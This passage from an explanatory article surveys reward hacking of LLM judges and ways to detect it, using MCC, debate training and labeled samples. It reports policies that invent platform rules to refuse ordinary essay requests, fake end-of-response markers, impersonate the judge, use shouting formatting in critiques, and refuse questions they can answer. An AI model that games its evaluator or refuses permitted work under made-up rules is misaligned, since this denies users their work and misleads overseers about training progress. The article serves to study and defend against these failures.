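The researchers read more than 100 responses from a Llama-3.1-8B policy and found that it had learned to refuse. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, the policy replied that platform rules forbade writing essays. It then added a false end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal and invented a rule against the specific request. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions to target this trick, but the judge kept rewarding such responses.

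The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts.

Judge noise did little to stop this exploit. The training judges sampled their reasoning at a temperature of 0.7, and the policy still learned to earn nearly the maximum score. The noise did not hide the exploit either, since anyone reading a few responses would have noticed it.

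The close relationship between the training judge and the reference judge probably made the problem worse. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges that didn't imitate the reference judge's reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter version agreed with the reference judge almost as well as the imitating version did, scoring 85.1 compared with 85.9. But policies trained with these judges exploited them in ways that the reference judge penalized. A developer should therefore avoid a reference judge that helped to train the training judge.

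An unrelated reference judge doesn't guarantee a warning of exploitation either. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B to produce math answers that the same model, acting as judge, would accept. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the trained model's wrong answers to other judges.

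| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |

With Llama as the reference judge, the gap on these wrong answers widened from 17 to 34 points, which was a clear warning. With Gemma, it shrank from 11 points to 1. A developer using Gemma would have seen judges from two model families increasingly agree, even though the policy hadn't improved.

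Changing the judge's task worked much better. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when instructed to recompute the solution, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's. This suits problems with one correct answer that the judge can find, but not essays or medical advice.

### How debate affected the judge's accuracy

When correct answers are available, a developer can measure directly whether the judge is getting worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between the judge's yes-or-no verdicts and the truth. In terms of J, the share of correct responses $\theta$ and the judge's acceptance rate $p$, it equals

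$$\mathrm{MCC} = J\,\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{p(1-p)}}$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. Random errors lower the MCC from the start, while exploitation makes it fall during training. Suppose 70% of responses are correct and the judge has a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.1, which gives an MCC of 0.69. If the policy learns to make its wrong answers more convincing and the false positive rate rises to 0.6, the MCC drops to 0.35, even though the acceptance rate increases from 69% to 81%.

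The MCC can also fall harmlessly, because more responses are correct. With the original error rates, it would be 0.56 if 90% of responses were correct. A developer should therefore check the error rates as well.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using the average of eight verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the reward. The policy still exploited the judge. The reward rose while the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy declined after peaking at 72.6%. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of the policy's responses included comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, a sign that a developer could notice without knowing any correct answers.

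In debate training, the same policy also plays a critic that argues against the solution before the judge decides. If the solver earns $r$, the critic earns $1-r$. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so slower learning may account for part of the delay in exploitation.

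The critic exploited the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe in their blog post on the study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, how even with a limit the critic used bold text and capitals to insist on catastrophic flaws. For tasks without correct answers, they suggest measuring progress with a more powerful judge kept out of training. That judge could also be fooled, as gpt-oss-120b was by the refusals.

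### Errors that spread to new questions

Some judge errors cause large losses that don't show up in an overall average. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied which errors a policy carries over to questions it wasn't trained on. In 814 runs, they trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. The judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct and accepted it if that probability exceeded a cutoff, so their errors were almost entirely consistent.

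A judge's errors about single answers hardly spread to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the policy trained on its rewards 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points.

The judge's errors about one kind of question did spread to other questions of that kind. Of the 750 training questions, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12 about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. A strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of the other former-state questions it had previously answered correctly. It could still answer most of them, getting 94% of the refused questions right when that reply was blocked. In a separate test, changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers from accepted to rejected raised the refusal rate from 5% to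 90%.

Eleven wrong rejections lower the average reward over 750 answers by 0.015, which is about one standard error in the earlier example of two checkpoints and could easily pass for noise. The overall refusal rate didn't reveal the loss either. Policies trained with judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 26.6. The judges concentrated the loss in a few kinds of question, while the random rejections spread it over many. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because they tended to reject the same answers.

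Policies also carry a grader's preferences about the form of an answer over to new questions. In all eight runs, training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers on new questions. This helps explain why a bonus for bulleted summaries is so dangerous, since the policy can add a summary to almost any response. Yue and Vance tested only short factual answers, apart from one inconclusive attempt to find a similar effect in an open-ended task.

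They recommend that, before training, the developer have the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently, and count the rejections for each kind of question. After training, the developer breaks down the refusals by kind of question too.

### Checking a sample against the truth

A sample of responses of known quality can reveal errors that all the judges share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a sample to estimate a judge's error rates. It then corrects the judge's acceptance rate by subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by J, the same correction that El Mansouri and colleagues apply to a single reward.

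The correction fails if the developer measures the error rates once and exploitation then changes them. Suppose half the responses are correct throughout training, and the judge starts with a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.1. It accepts 55% of responses, from which the formula correctly estimates that 50% are correct. If the policy then raises the false positive rate to 0.6, the judge accepts 75%, and the formula, still using the old rates, estimates that 79% are correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies differences in J between models as the key risk of sharing one set of error rates. J can also differ between checkpoints of the same policy.

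The developer therefore needs newly labeled responses at each check. Labeling 100 accepted responses each time is enough to notice a large change, such as a rise from 10% to 25% in the share that is actually bad, which is a difference of almost three standard errors. The labels should be separate from any used to improve the judge's prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories.

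During a run, a developer could combine these checks by having both judges score responses to the same 1,000 prompts every few dozen steps. The developer could then call the training judge ten more times on the responses whose scores from that judge rose most, to see which increases were noise. A person would have to check whether the remaining responses are really better, or the developer could compare them with an answer key. The developer should also label a random sample of accepted responses, even when both judges' scores are rising. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, such a sample would have exposed the refusals that the reference judge missed.
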